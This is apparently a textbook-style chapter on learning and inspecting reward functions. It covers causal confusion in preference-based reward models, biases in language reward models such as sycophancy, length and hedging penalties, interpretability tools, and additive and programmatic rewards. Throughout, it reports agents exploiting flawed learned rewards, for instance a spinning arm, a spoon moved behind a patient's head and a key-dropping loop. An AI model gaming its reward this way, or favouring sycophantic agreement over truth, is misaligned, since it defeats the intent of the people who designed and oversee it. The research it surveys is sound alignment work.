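Suppose every follower in the training flights approached from behind and never came closer than 20. The "too close" unit then always outputs 0, and a network without it, with the reward $20-x$, fits both the training comparisons and held-out comparisons from the same flights equally well. But at distance 0 it gives +20 instead of −20, so an agent trained on it flies into the leader. A reader would notice that something was missing in the two-unit network.

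*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly this error in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Almost all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute difference, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head scored better than feeding the patient.

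They call this causal confusion, meaning that the reward model relies on something that merely correlates with what people prefer. They studied it in three tasks with a known true reward, including Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, and Itch Scratching, where a robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. They trained an expert on the true reward and made it act at random part of the time to get attempts of varying quality. They then labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts according to the true reward, fitted a reward network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to the labels, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

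| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return of first policy | Learned return of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that, under the learned reward, the failing policy scores higher than the competent one in every task. The training procedure therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, but that reward was wrong.

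In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the network had learned a slight positive effect of speed. This effect hardly changes comparisons at ordinary speeds, so it barely affects test accuracy. But a spinning arm moves far faster than anything in the training data, and at those speeds the effect outweighs everything else.

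Tien and colleagues then tried the obvious remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal in Reacher, but not in Feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input. Larger networks did not reliably help, and penalizing departures from the training data made performance worse. Validation accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward model to use. Some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others that had 98.5% accuracy and less training data.

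The Itch Scratching result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that deep networks make hand-designed features unnecessary. The researchers gave the network more data, more units, perfect labels and every relevant measurement, and removed the irrelevant ones, but the policy still failed. Performance rose sharply only when they added a hand-designed input that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch.

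Missing inputs were as harmful here as in the linear case. In the Feeding task, the learned policy succeeded 4% of the time when the reward model could not observe the food, compared with 97.3% when the model could observe it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The reward model therefore needed this information to learn from the preferences, even though the robot could feed someone without it.

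These experiments used a fixed set of comparisons, which makes the problem worse. The large dataset has 52,326 comparisons, exactly the number of pairs that 324 attempts can form, so it probably covers only a few hundred attempts. Christiano and colleagues instead kept asking people to compare the agent's newest behaviour, and they saw similar failures when they stopped. In Pong, a reward model trained only on early clips sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. Fresh comparisons should quickly correct a reward that favours a spinning arm, since anyone can see that the arm is not reaching for its target. They help less when the error is hard to see, as with a confident but false answer.

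Reading the reward would not prevent every failure of this general kind. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of fetching it. The reward was correct, so someone reading it would have found no error.

### Equal accuracy, different rewards

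If comparisons don't determine what a reward model does on unusual inputs, two models trained on the same comparisons should differ on those inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with language models. They pretrained five copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes.

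The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

The differences appeared in best-of-$n$ selection, where a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers out of 16 more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. The choice depended partly on the pretraining seed. Reward models with other seeds gave the chosen answers significantly lower scores than models that shared the chooser's seed, which near-ties between good answers would not explain. This gap did not close in larger models. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, because it moves the answers further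 from the ones that people compared.

One remedy is to average several reward models, in the hope that their individual errors cancel out. When a single large reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. An average of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and an average of five with different pretraining seeds reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so the figures may be too favourable.

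Averaging several reward models can't remove errors that they all share. After reinforcement learning on the helpfulness reward, about half of the answers were in list format, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long, and models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. The averaged reward and the individual reward models all gave these outputs high scores.

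The bias towards lists is a particularly good example of a hidden error. The preference data showed no such bias, and the reward models' test accuracy didn't reveal it either. The researchers found it by looking at what the trained models wrote.

### Biases in current language reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured known and suspected biases in five openly available reward models. Three are from the Skywork series, including one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time, and one is from AllenAI. The fifth, from 2023, is built on the smaller language model DeBERTa. The table gives three of the bias measurements and each model's accuracy on RewardBench2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat.

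| Reward model | RewardBench2 accuracy | Correct answer wins, short | Correct answer wins, long | Accuracy lost when correct answer hedges | Wrong user suggestion wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 26.4% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
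| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

For the length columns, the researchers paired a wrong solution to a school maths problem with a correct one. The correct solution was either about as long as the wrong one or padded to nearly three times the length. Padding doesn't make a solution less correct, so the scores in the two columns should match. The old model had the familiar bias in favour of length, and did no better than chance unless the correct solution was longer. The newer models have the opposite bias. The AllenAI model, for example, lost 25 points when the correct solution was padded. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

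Among the more varied RewardBench2 answers, longer ones still tend to score higher. The rank correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for the old model and 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that longer answers often contain more information, so some of this correlation is legitimate. Whether a model has a length bias, and in which direction, depends on what else the test holds constant.

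Newer reward models still penalize hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 23 to 31 points when the alternative was a wrong answer stated flatly. The old model's accuracy fell less, but only because it was much lower to begin with. When both answers are wrong, the hedged one should score higher because it at least expresses doubt, but on maths questions Skywork-Llama-8B scored it higher only 0.7% of the time. A chatbot trained on such a reward learns to sound certain whether or not it is right.

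The last column measures sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. It includes only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. The researchers then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The best of the newer models scored the wrong answer higher about 24% of the time and the worst 58%, close to the old model's 63%.

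Fein and colleagues also report two biases that they say nobody had described in reward models before. The first is that the order of a question's answer options affects the scores. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, though the difference was 3 points or less on three other question sets. The second is that all five reward models score the writing styles of particular language models higher or lower. This effect is weak on average, with correlations of about 0.1, but the correlations reach 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles, and the newer models are no better than the old one.

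All the models tested have at most about 8 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the private reward models behind commercial chatbots. Most of the tests use questions with a single correct answer, which makes errors easy to identify but leaves out much of what people ask chatbots.

Some of these biases are easier to correct than others. Fein and colleagues removed a single direction from $h$, which reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the length and position biases in several, with little loss of accuracy. The same operation on sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems, because a linear correction could not separate deserved from undeserved agreement in the network's representation. Biases can also be entangled. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a chatbot to exploit either length bias or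 sycophancy alone also made it worse on the other.

A reward model can also learn the bias in its labels. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, trained standard reward models on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias, and the models largely reproduced it. This would count as accuracy in a test on held-out labels with the same bias.

### Testing without reading

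Researchers found every bias in that table by writing pairs of answers that differed in one respect and comparing their scores, without having to know what any entry of $h$ means. The same approach would catch the errors in the smaller examples. An engineer who suspects an error in the feeding reward can score a state with the spoon behind the patient's head, and one who suspects an error in the Chase reward can score a state with the follower at distance 0. These checks take seconds and don't require training an agent.

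Deep reward models work on images and text, for which nobody has a short list of measured features, and the best of them picked the right answer in almost nine out of ten RewardBench2 cases. This is the best practical argument for keeping them and testing them hard. A readable model that scored much lower would also be biased, at least in the sense of getting many cases wrong.

But testing finds an error only if someone thinks to test for it. Reward models had been in use for years before Fein and colleagues checked whether the order of the options affected their scores, and Eisenstein and colleagues noticed the lists only after training on the reward. In the two-feature version of Chase, a program can score all 6,100 combinations of whole-number distance and altitude. The network baseline of Bewley and colleagues takes 30 features. At ten values each, that makes $10^{30}$ combinations, which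 is too many to score, so someone has to choose which ones to check.

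## Tools for inspecting a trained deep reward model

Inspection tools can help an engineer decide which inputs to check. They describe a trained reward model in a form a person can examine, such as a map of the inputs that mattered, a ranked list of words, a few training examples or a number for each part of the network. These explanations are all post hoc, so each can be wrong about the model.

### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

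In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believe they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They expect rewards to be easier to understand than the agents trained on them, because a goal is often simpler than the way to reach it. For example, a visitor being driven to the airport in a strange city can predict that the car will arrive there without being able to predict the driver's next turn.

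A saliency map shows how strongly the reward for one input depends on each part of that input. One version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the reward changes as each input number changes slightly. A single pixel seldom matters in a game image, so for Atari games the researchers blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the reward changed. They used the maps to form hypotheses about what a network might be doing, then checked these with counterfactual inputs, which they made by hand and which might never occur in the task.

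In their simplest task, an agent moves around an 11 by 11 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The network receives images of the grid before and after each move. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so the true rule requires the earlier image to locate the goal. But the gradients were much larger for the later image. The researchers guessed that the network gave 1 whenever the later image contained no visible goal. When they deleted the goal from the grid, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, it gave a reward close to 0. The wrong rule had fit the training data because the goal disappeared only when the agent stood on it.

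The reward model for the game Seaquest learned a similar shortcut and relied mostly on the score display. The displayed score changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed. In Breakout the display updates one step too late to be useful, so the network relied on the ball instead. All these networks learned shortcuts even though they were trained on the true reward, which has none of the errors and gaps of human feedback.

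Saliency maps can also miss the most important rule in a reward. In the Chase task, the gradient at distance 35 and altitude 80 is −1 for distance and 0 for altitude. The altitude gradient is also 0 at every other safe height, because the reward depends on altitude only through the jump at 50. In the small readable network described earlier, the altitude gradient differs from 0 only between 49 and 50. An engineer could look at many maps and conclude that altitude doesn't matter, whereas one counterfactual input at altitude 45 would show the −100 penalty.

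Michaud and colleagues' tools showed when a reward model's output changed, but not whether an error would lead to bad behaviour. They trained agents in a version of the grid with goals in both corners, where the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, instead of the true values of 1 and 0. These agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, since reaching a goal was still the best thing they could do. But if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to it.

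### Scoring every one-word answer

Counterfactual inputs require someone to guess what is worth trying. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids the guessing by testing every possible one-token answer to a question. Tokens are the units in which a language model processes text, mostly words and pieces of words. For a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2. The scores rank all the answers from best to worst.

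They applied this to ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, from five developers. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first, and most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code. Its second-lowest score out of 128,000 went to "homosexuals", which scored below "jihadists".

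Few people would have thought to use this question to test for that last error. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear in the training data mostly inside offensive answers that people rejected, so the model learned to penalize the names. They compared the reward models' rankings with data from a website where 12,515 internet users made 1.8 million choices between pairs of items from Wikipedia. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The users don't represent the general population, but it is hard to explain so large a gap by who visited the website.

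Across all the items, the rank correlation between the models and the users ranged from 0.22 to 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between models was higher, averaging 0.55, but still too low to treat them as interchangeable. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

The search revealed two other biases. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, this bias remained in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, in five when it asked for the greatest and in two when it asked for the best. The models also didn't treat "best" and "worst" as opposites. Evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions.

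Exhaustive search is impossible even for two-token answers, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 65 billion of them. For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that starts from some text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, though it may not find the maximum. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best single token scored 4.6, while the algorithm found a three-token answer around the word "LIFE" that scored 9.4. Many of the longer results were ungrammatical or full of emojis. The best one-word answer is therefore a poor guide to which answer of any length scores highest, and chatbots are rarely asked for one word. The ranking is better evidence of what a reward model associates with good and bad than of what a chatbot trained on it would write.

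A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), investigates where the differences between models come from. It repeats the search with 54 versions of the question and groups the words using dictionaries compiled by psychologists. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did. The Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The original language models show the same difference before any preference training, in the probabilities they assign to these words as answers.

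The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank during the first third of training and then stayed constant. The two models converged only with about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a model built on Qwen, a third family, differed from both. Christian and colleagues point out that these differences are systematic and follow the model family, unlike differences between random seeds. A developer who reads every comparison in the preference data could therefore still miss the reason for a score.

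### Tracing a score to training comparisons

Other errors do come from the training comparisons. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from a chatbot's bad answer and look for the comparisons that led to its high score.

Their method uses the features $h$ that the network's final layer computes for an answer. Each training comparison has a feature difference, which is the $h$ of the preferred answer minus the $h$ of the rejected one. Training pushes the reward of these differences up. If a new answer's features are a weighted average of some of these differences, its reward is the same weighted average of their rewards. The method sorts the comparisons by how close their differences are to the new answer's features. It then adds them to a list, closest first, until some weighted average of the list matches the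 answer. (If no average of all the comparisons can match it, the method first moves the answer to the nearest point that one can match.)

For example, a reward model with weights (2, 1) and no constant gives an answer with features (2, 1) a score of 5. Suppose two comparisons have feature differences of (3, 0) and (1, 2), with rewards of 6 and 4. The differences average to (2, 1) and the rewards average to 5, so the explanation is that the two comparisons account equally for the score.

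In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to look professional for a job interview at a coffee shop, and the chatbot suggests leggings and a cropped sweater. In one of the comparisons the method finds, people had preferred an answer recommending leggings, which was reasonable because the question was about comfortable casual trousers for girls. Someone who sees the two examples side by side can understand the mistake at once, without knowing what any feature means.

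However, the explanation depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Adding 10 to the first feature of every answer would raise all scores by 20 and change no preference. The differences (3, 0) and (1, 2) would stay the same, but the answer would move to (12, 1). The nearest point that the two comparisons can match would then be (3, 0), so the method would assign all responsibility to the first comparison.

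Similarity also doesn't show that a comparison caused the score. Every comparison helped train the layers that compute $h$, so one could have affected the score without being similar to the answer. The direct test would be to retrain without the suspected comparisons. Liu and colleagues use a test that takes less computation. They reverse the training on the comparisons they find, which make up about 2% of the reward data, and then train the chatbot further on the prompts it had answered badly. On those prompts, the new answers beat the old ones 69% to 81% of the time, according to a separate reward model and GPT-4. This makes the method useful for repairs, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because extra training on the failed prompts could have improved the answers whichever comparisons the researchers had picked.

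### Splitting a score into contributions

The training data can't show how the network arrives at a score. Nadaf wrote the reward-lens software, released with his 2026 preprint, to inspect the inside of such networks. It relies on the last step being linear, $r = w\cdot h+b$, and on each layer of a language model adding to the values in a running list of numbers instead of replacing them.

Each of the 32 layers in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the two models he tested, makes two additions to the list. An attention block adds information from earlier parts of the text, and a feed-forward block adds the result of further processing. Call the starting list $e$ and the two additions of layer $l$ $a_l$ and $m_l$. The final list is then

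$$h = e + \sum_{l=0}^{31}(a_l+m_l).$$

Putting this into the formula for the score gives

$$r = w\cdot e + \sum_{l=0}^{31}(w\cdot a_l + w\cdot m_l) + b.$$

This is the same algebra that factored the weights out of the return of a linear reward. The score is now the sum of a constant and 65 contributions, each a single signed number. For a pair of answers, subtracting one set of contributions from the other shows where the difference in score comes from.

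The formula leaves out a rescaling step, in which the network divides the list by its overall size before applying the weights. For any one answer, that size is a single number, so the split remains exact if every contribution is divided by it. But the size depends on all the additions together, so changing one of them changes the others' share of the score. Nadaf treats the rescaling as part of $w$.

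He applied the split to about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench for each of two models. The second, ArmoRM, scores 19 qualities and combines them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so he used the average of its 19 weight vectors as an approximation. The feed-forward block of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs, for both models and every category he lists. Stopping the sum partway shows how the preference builds up. In Skywork, the difference in score did not reach half its final value until about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through on average. These results may suggest that the last few layers decide which answer is better.

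### Swapping activity between two answers

Activation patching tests such a conclusion by intervening. It needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and works as follows:

1. Run the rejected answer through the network and store what one block adds to the list.
2. Run the preferred answer, but overwrite that block's additions with the stored ones.
3. Let the later layers carry on from there, and measure how much the score has changed.

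If the score falls sharply, the preferred answer's high score depended on that block. Swapping in the other direction tests whether the block alone can raise the rejected answer's score. Repeating the swap for all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair on one high-end graphics processor, while computing the contributions takes ten seconds.

The two measurements can rank the same blocks in opposite orders. Suppose an early block A outputs 1, which the reward weights ignore. A later block B multiplies A's output by 5 and adds the result to the score. A third block, C, outputs five times A's output minus whatever B has already supplied. Normally A contributes 0, B contributes 5 and C contributes 0, so B appears responsible for the whole score. But if an engineer sets B's output to 0, C supplies the 5 and the score doesn't change. Setting A's output to 0 reduces the score to 0, so A has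 the largest effect under intervention even though its direct contribution is 0.

Nadaf compared the two rankings of the 64 blocks with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

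A large contribution therefore didn't indicate that swapping a block would have a large effect, and on Skywork the relationship was, if anything, the reverse. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the three largest contributions came from the feed-forward blocks of the last three layers, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but swapping those blocks had almost no effect. The largest effect, 30.3 points, came from swapping the feed-forward block of the first layer. This example fits Nadaf's explanation that parallel paths can make up for a missing late block, but nothing later can restore what an early block failed to supply.

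These correlations come from one pair of answers per category, so each mean covers only three pairs, compared with the 695 used for the contributions. Three pairs are enough to show that the two rankings can disagree badly, but not to estimate how often they do. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and someone else should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figures.

The largest effect, a change of 30 points, is suspiciously large. Skywork's scores for preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness category differ by 6.4 points on average. If the swap simply made the rest of the network respond as it would to the rejected answer, the score should fall by about the difference between the two answers' scores. The much larger change suggests that the swap put the network into a state that neither answer would produce. This can easily happen because the method swaps activity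 position by position, and the tenth word of one answer has nothing to do with the tenth word of the other. The software includes a check for such abnormal states. The comparison is also uneven, because the contributions come only from the last position in the text, while the swap changes every position the two answers share.

A list of contributions doesn't necessarily identify what causes the score. It shows where the network adds up the score, which may be much later in the network than the parts that recognize a good answer. An engineer who deletes the largest contributor to a bias may find that the bias is still there.

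Interventions can also be uninformative. Nadaf extracted directions in $h$ for six concepts, including confidence and hedging, and added each one to the network's activity. All six raised Skywork's score linearly, each with a slope about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with $w$. We would expect this from adding a direction just before a linear head, whether or not the network uses the concept. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so if both raise the score by almost the same amount, their directions probably share something unrelated to either concept.

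Splitting a score by layer can show that layer 31 added 5.6 points, but not what the points were for. The same algebra can also split a score into the contributions of sparse features. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a reward that it reconstructs from a chatbot's behaviour before and after training.

### When the reward model writes its reasons

Some reward models are language models that write a critique of an answer and then score the answer. The critique is the easiest of all these explanations to read. A person can see, for example, that an answer lost points for a wrong date, look up the date and decide whether the model was right.

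But the final score can depend on the prompt and the answer as well as on the critique, so the network may penalize an answer for its length while its critique discusses the answer's dates. Training may not prevent this if developers reward the model only for picking the answer that people preferred, because a correct pick then earns the same reward whether the critique is sound or irrelevant.

One can test the link between a critique and the score much as activation patching tests a block, by keeping the answer fixed, replacing the critique with one that reaches the opposite conclusion, and having the model score the answer again. If the score stays the same, the critique didn't determine it.

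A model can pass that test even when its critiques are misleading. Suppose it is biased towards lists, like the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues studied. It might call every answer in ordinary paragraphs "hard to follow" and lower the score. It would still pass, because changing the critique would change the score. To find the bias, someone has to rewrite the same answer as a list and check whether the criticism disappears.

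## Additive, symbolic and automaton-based rewards

Testing a deep network or explaining it afterwards doesn't show how it scores inputs that nobody examined. The alternative is to start from a linear reward, which is easy to read, and relax its restrictions. A designer can replace each feature's weight with a curve, allow any short formula or program, or give the reward a memory of earlier steps.

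### One curve per feature

An additive reward has one curve for each feature. For Chase it is

$$r(x,a) = f(x) + g(a).$$

Statisticians call this a generalized additive model. A person can plot $f$ and $g$ separately and see from the peak of $f$ that the best distance is 20. Only the shape of each curve matters, because adding 5 to $f$ and subtracting 5 from $g$ leaves their sum unchanged.

The altitude override doesn't fit this form. For any choice of curves,

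$$r(20,60) + r(60,40) = r(20,40) + r(60,60),$$

since both sides equal $f(20)+f(60)+g(40)+g(60)$. In the true reward, the left side is 0 − 100 = −100 and the right side is −100 − 40 = −140.

This particular error is mild. Suppose $f(x)$ is $-|x-20|$, and $g(a)$ is −100 below altitude 50 and 0 above it. This additive reward scores every safe step correctly. It gives low steps between −100 and −140 instead of a flat −100, so they still score worse than all the safe ones. Its only mistake is to prefer low steps near the leader to low steps far away. (The original Chase function, which adds the altitude penalty to the distance term, has exactly this form.)

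The error is serious when one feature reverses the preference over another, as with the earlier driver who speeds except near police. An additive reward gives driving fast the same advantage, $f(\text{fast})-f(\text{slow})$, whether or not police are nearby, so it favours speeding in both cases or in neither.

The usual repair adds a term for each pair of features:

$$r(z) = \sum_j f_j(z_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(z_j,z_k).$$

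Chase needs only one pair term, which equals $|x-20|$ below altitude 50 and 0 elsewhere. This cancels the distance curve wherever the follower is too low. A person can view a pair term as a coloured map, but this version of Chase has only two features, so the map could just as well show the whole reward. With 30 features, there are 30 curves and 435 maps. At ten values per feature, the curves contain 300 numbers and the maps 43,500. A rule that depends on three features at once would require looking through another 4,060 terms.

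A designer can limit this by including only the groups of features that are likely to interact. Decision analysts call the result a generalized additive independence (GAI) model. According to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012), plain additive models were still by far the most common in practice.

### An additive reward for treating patients

Few researchers have learned additive rewards. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, say that nobody had used additive models for inverse reinforcement learning before them. They wanted to recover what doctors are trying to achieve. Doctors often aim to keep a measurement in a middle range, such as a temperature between 36 and 38 degrees. This is the same problem as in the distance-20 example.

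The reward model scores the state that a treatment is expected to produce, because doctors choose treatments for their effects. It learns to distinguish the expert's decisions from a learner's, while the learner trains on the resulting reward until its decisions are hard to tell from the expert's.

The first test used a simulated sepsis patient with four vital signs and 1,440 possible states. The demonstrations were 5,000 trajectories from an optimal policy. The true reward was additive with curved terms in one version and linear in the other. The table gives each learned policy's true return, with a discount factor of 0.9.

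| Reward model | Return when the true reward is additive | Return when the true reward is linear |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −6.449 | 1.698 |
| Additive | −0.894 | 1.682 |
| Neural network | −0.947 | 1.687 |
| Expert | −0.883 | 1.708 |

The additive model did about as well as the network in both versions, and a person can plot its curves. The linear model failed badly when the true reward was curved. But Chang and colleagues chose a true reward that an additive model can represent, so the experiment doesn't show how such a model performs when there is an override.

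The curves also showed errors in the rewards that would have been hard to notice from the policies' returns or behavior. A second additive model, which scored the current state instead of the predicted one, earned a return of −0.931 but got the shape of the glucose curve wrong. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a linear true reward, the linear model earned 0.343 against the expert's 0.345, although its weight on glucose had the wrong sign.

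Chang and colleagues then applied the method to hospital records of patients with low blood pressure. They report that the additive reward matched several clinical guidelines, while linear rewards often contradicted them. There was no true reward to compare with, so agreement with guidelines is the best evidence available, but it doesn't show whether the reward captures what these doctors wanted or what the guidelines recommend.

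*Nonparametric Additive Value Functions* (2023) fits curves of this kind to the expected return after each action and applies them to recovery from surgery. These curves combine the reward with predictions about what will happen next, so they don't show the reward separately.

### Searching for a formula

The Chase reward fits on one line of code:

`-100 if a < 50 else -abs(x - 20)`

Symbolic regression searches for short formulas that fit a set of data. This search is difficult. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) explains that the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length and that researchers think the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case.

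The line above has ten parts: the condition, the less-than sign, $a$, 50, −100, the minus sign, the absolute value, the subtraction, $x$ and 20. If each part could be any of ten symbols, counting "some constant" as one symbol, there would be ten billion strings of this length. Most are not valid formulas, but a valid formula with three constants still has about eight million versions if each constant is a whole number from −100 to 100.

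Small improvements don't always lead towards the right formula here, so a search can't always rely on them to avoid most of these candidates. Suppose the search has reached the reward $-x$ and is comparing flights of equal length that stay above altitude 50. Adding the absolute value gives $-|x|$, which is the same because distances are never negative. Subtracting 20 gives $-(x-20)$, which raises every reward by 20 and changes no preference. Neither change improves the fit, but $-|x-20|$ needs both, so a search that keeps only improvements can't reach it one change at a time.

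The neural network from the earlier section on deep rewards doesn't get stuck in quite this way, because gradient descent adjusts thousands of weights a little at a time. A formula either includes the absolute value or leaves it out, with no intermediate steps.

### Programs with blanks

An engineer who understands the task can shorten the search by writing most of the program. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), the engineer writes a sketch, which is a program with some numbers left blank, and the method learns those numbers from demonstrations.

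In the Door-Key task, an agent in an 8 by 8 grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The sketch specifies which events matter but leaves the amounts blank, such as the reward for picking up the key and the penalty for dropping it before the door is open. These amounts have to be balanced against each other. If picking up the key earns 1 and dropping it costs 0.5, the agent gains 0.5 each time it does both, and it can repeat this forever without going near the door. If the penalty for closing the door is too large, an agent that is still learning may avoid the door altogether.

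Anyone who reads the finished program can find the key-dropping loophole by adding two numbers. The method also lets engineers rule it out in advance by constraining the blanks. For instance, they can require that the two numbers never add up to more than zero and that nothing earns more than reaching the goal.

The method fills in the program's blanks by training a neural network to tell the agent's trajectories from the expert's, then shifting towards reward amounts under which the network makes more mistakes. The agent trains on the most likely program so far. With ten demonstrations, the agent learned Door-Key in fewer steps than agents trained on the default reward, which pays only at the goal. One demonstration worked as well as ten. Two methods that learned a neural reward from demonstrations scored close to zero.

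The learned programs also worked in larger versions of each task. A program learned in a two-room maze trained agents in a nine-room maze, again faster than the alternatives. That maze needed more data, and performance fell sharply with fewer than six demonstrations.

The comparison with neural rewards is uneven because the sketch already contains most of the relevant knowledge about the task, while the neural methods had to learn from ten demonstrations that keys and doors matter. As a fairer test of whether the learned amounts add anything to the sketch, Zhou and Li filled its blanks with random numbers that met the constraints. In Door-Key, these random programs beat the default reward but trained agents more slowly than the learned program. In a harder task with a corridor of rooms, they trained agents more slowly than the default reward. So a program can be readable and satisfy all of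 its author's constraints but still be a poor reward for training.

### Code written by language models

Language models can now write the whole reward program. Eureka (2023) gives a language model a description of the task, trains an agent on the reward code the model writes, and feeds the agent's performance back to improve the code. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRACE* that Eureka measures performance with the true reward, which people don't have when they need to learn a reward. Their method needs only demonstrations.

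GRACE starts by showing a language model some states from expert trajectories and some from a random agent. The model writes several Python functions meant to score the expert's states higher. GRACE then improves these functions through evolutionary search. It picks a function, favouring those that separate the two sets of states well, and shows the language model the function's code and the states it scored wrongly. The model returns a revised function, and GRACE keeps only the best functions after each round. It can also train an agent on the best function and add the agent's trajectories to the negative examples, which exposes loopholes that a random agent would be unlikely to find.

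This kind of search can combine the two changes that $-x$ needs into a single step, because a language model can rewrite the whole expression when shown that the highest scores go to the wrong distances.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of grid mazes with instructions such as opening two doors in order. GRACE used eight demonstrations per task, while the neural baseline, GAIL, had 2,000. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

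| Task | Trained on true reward | Trained on GRACE's code | Trained on GAIL's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Pick up an object by location | 21% | 26% | 0% |
| Place an object between others (new task) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Open the matching door (new task) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

Part of the large difference between eight demonstrations and 2,000 may come from the inputs. GRACE's functions received an exact list of which object was in each square, while the GAIL network scored pictures of the grid.

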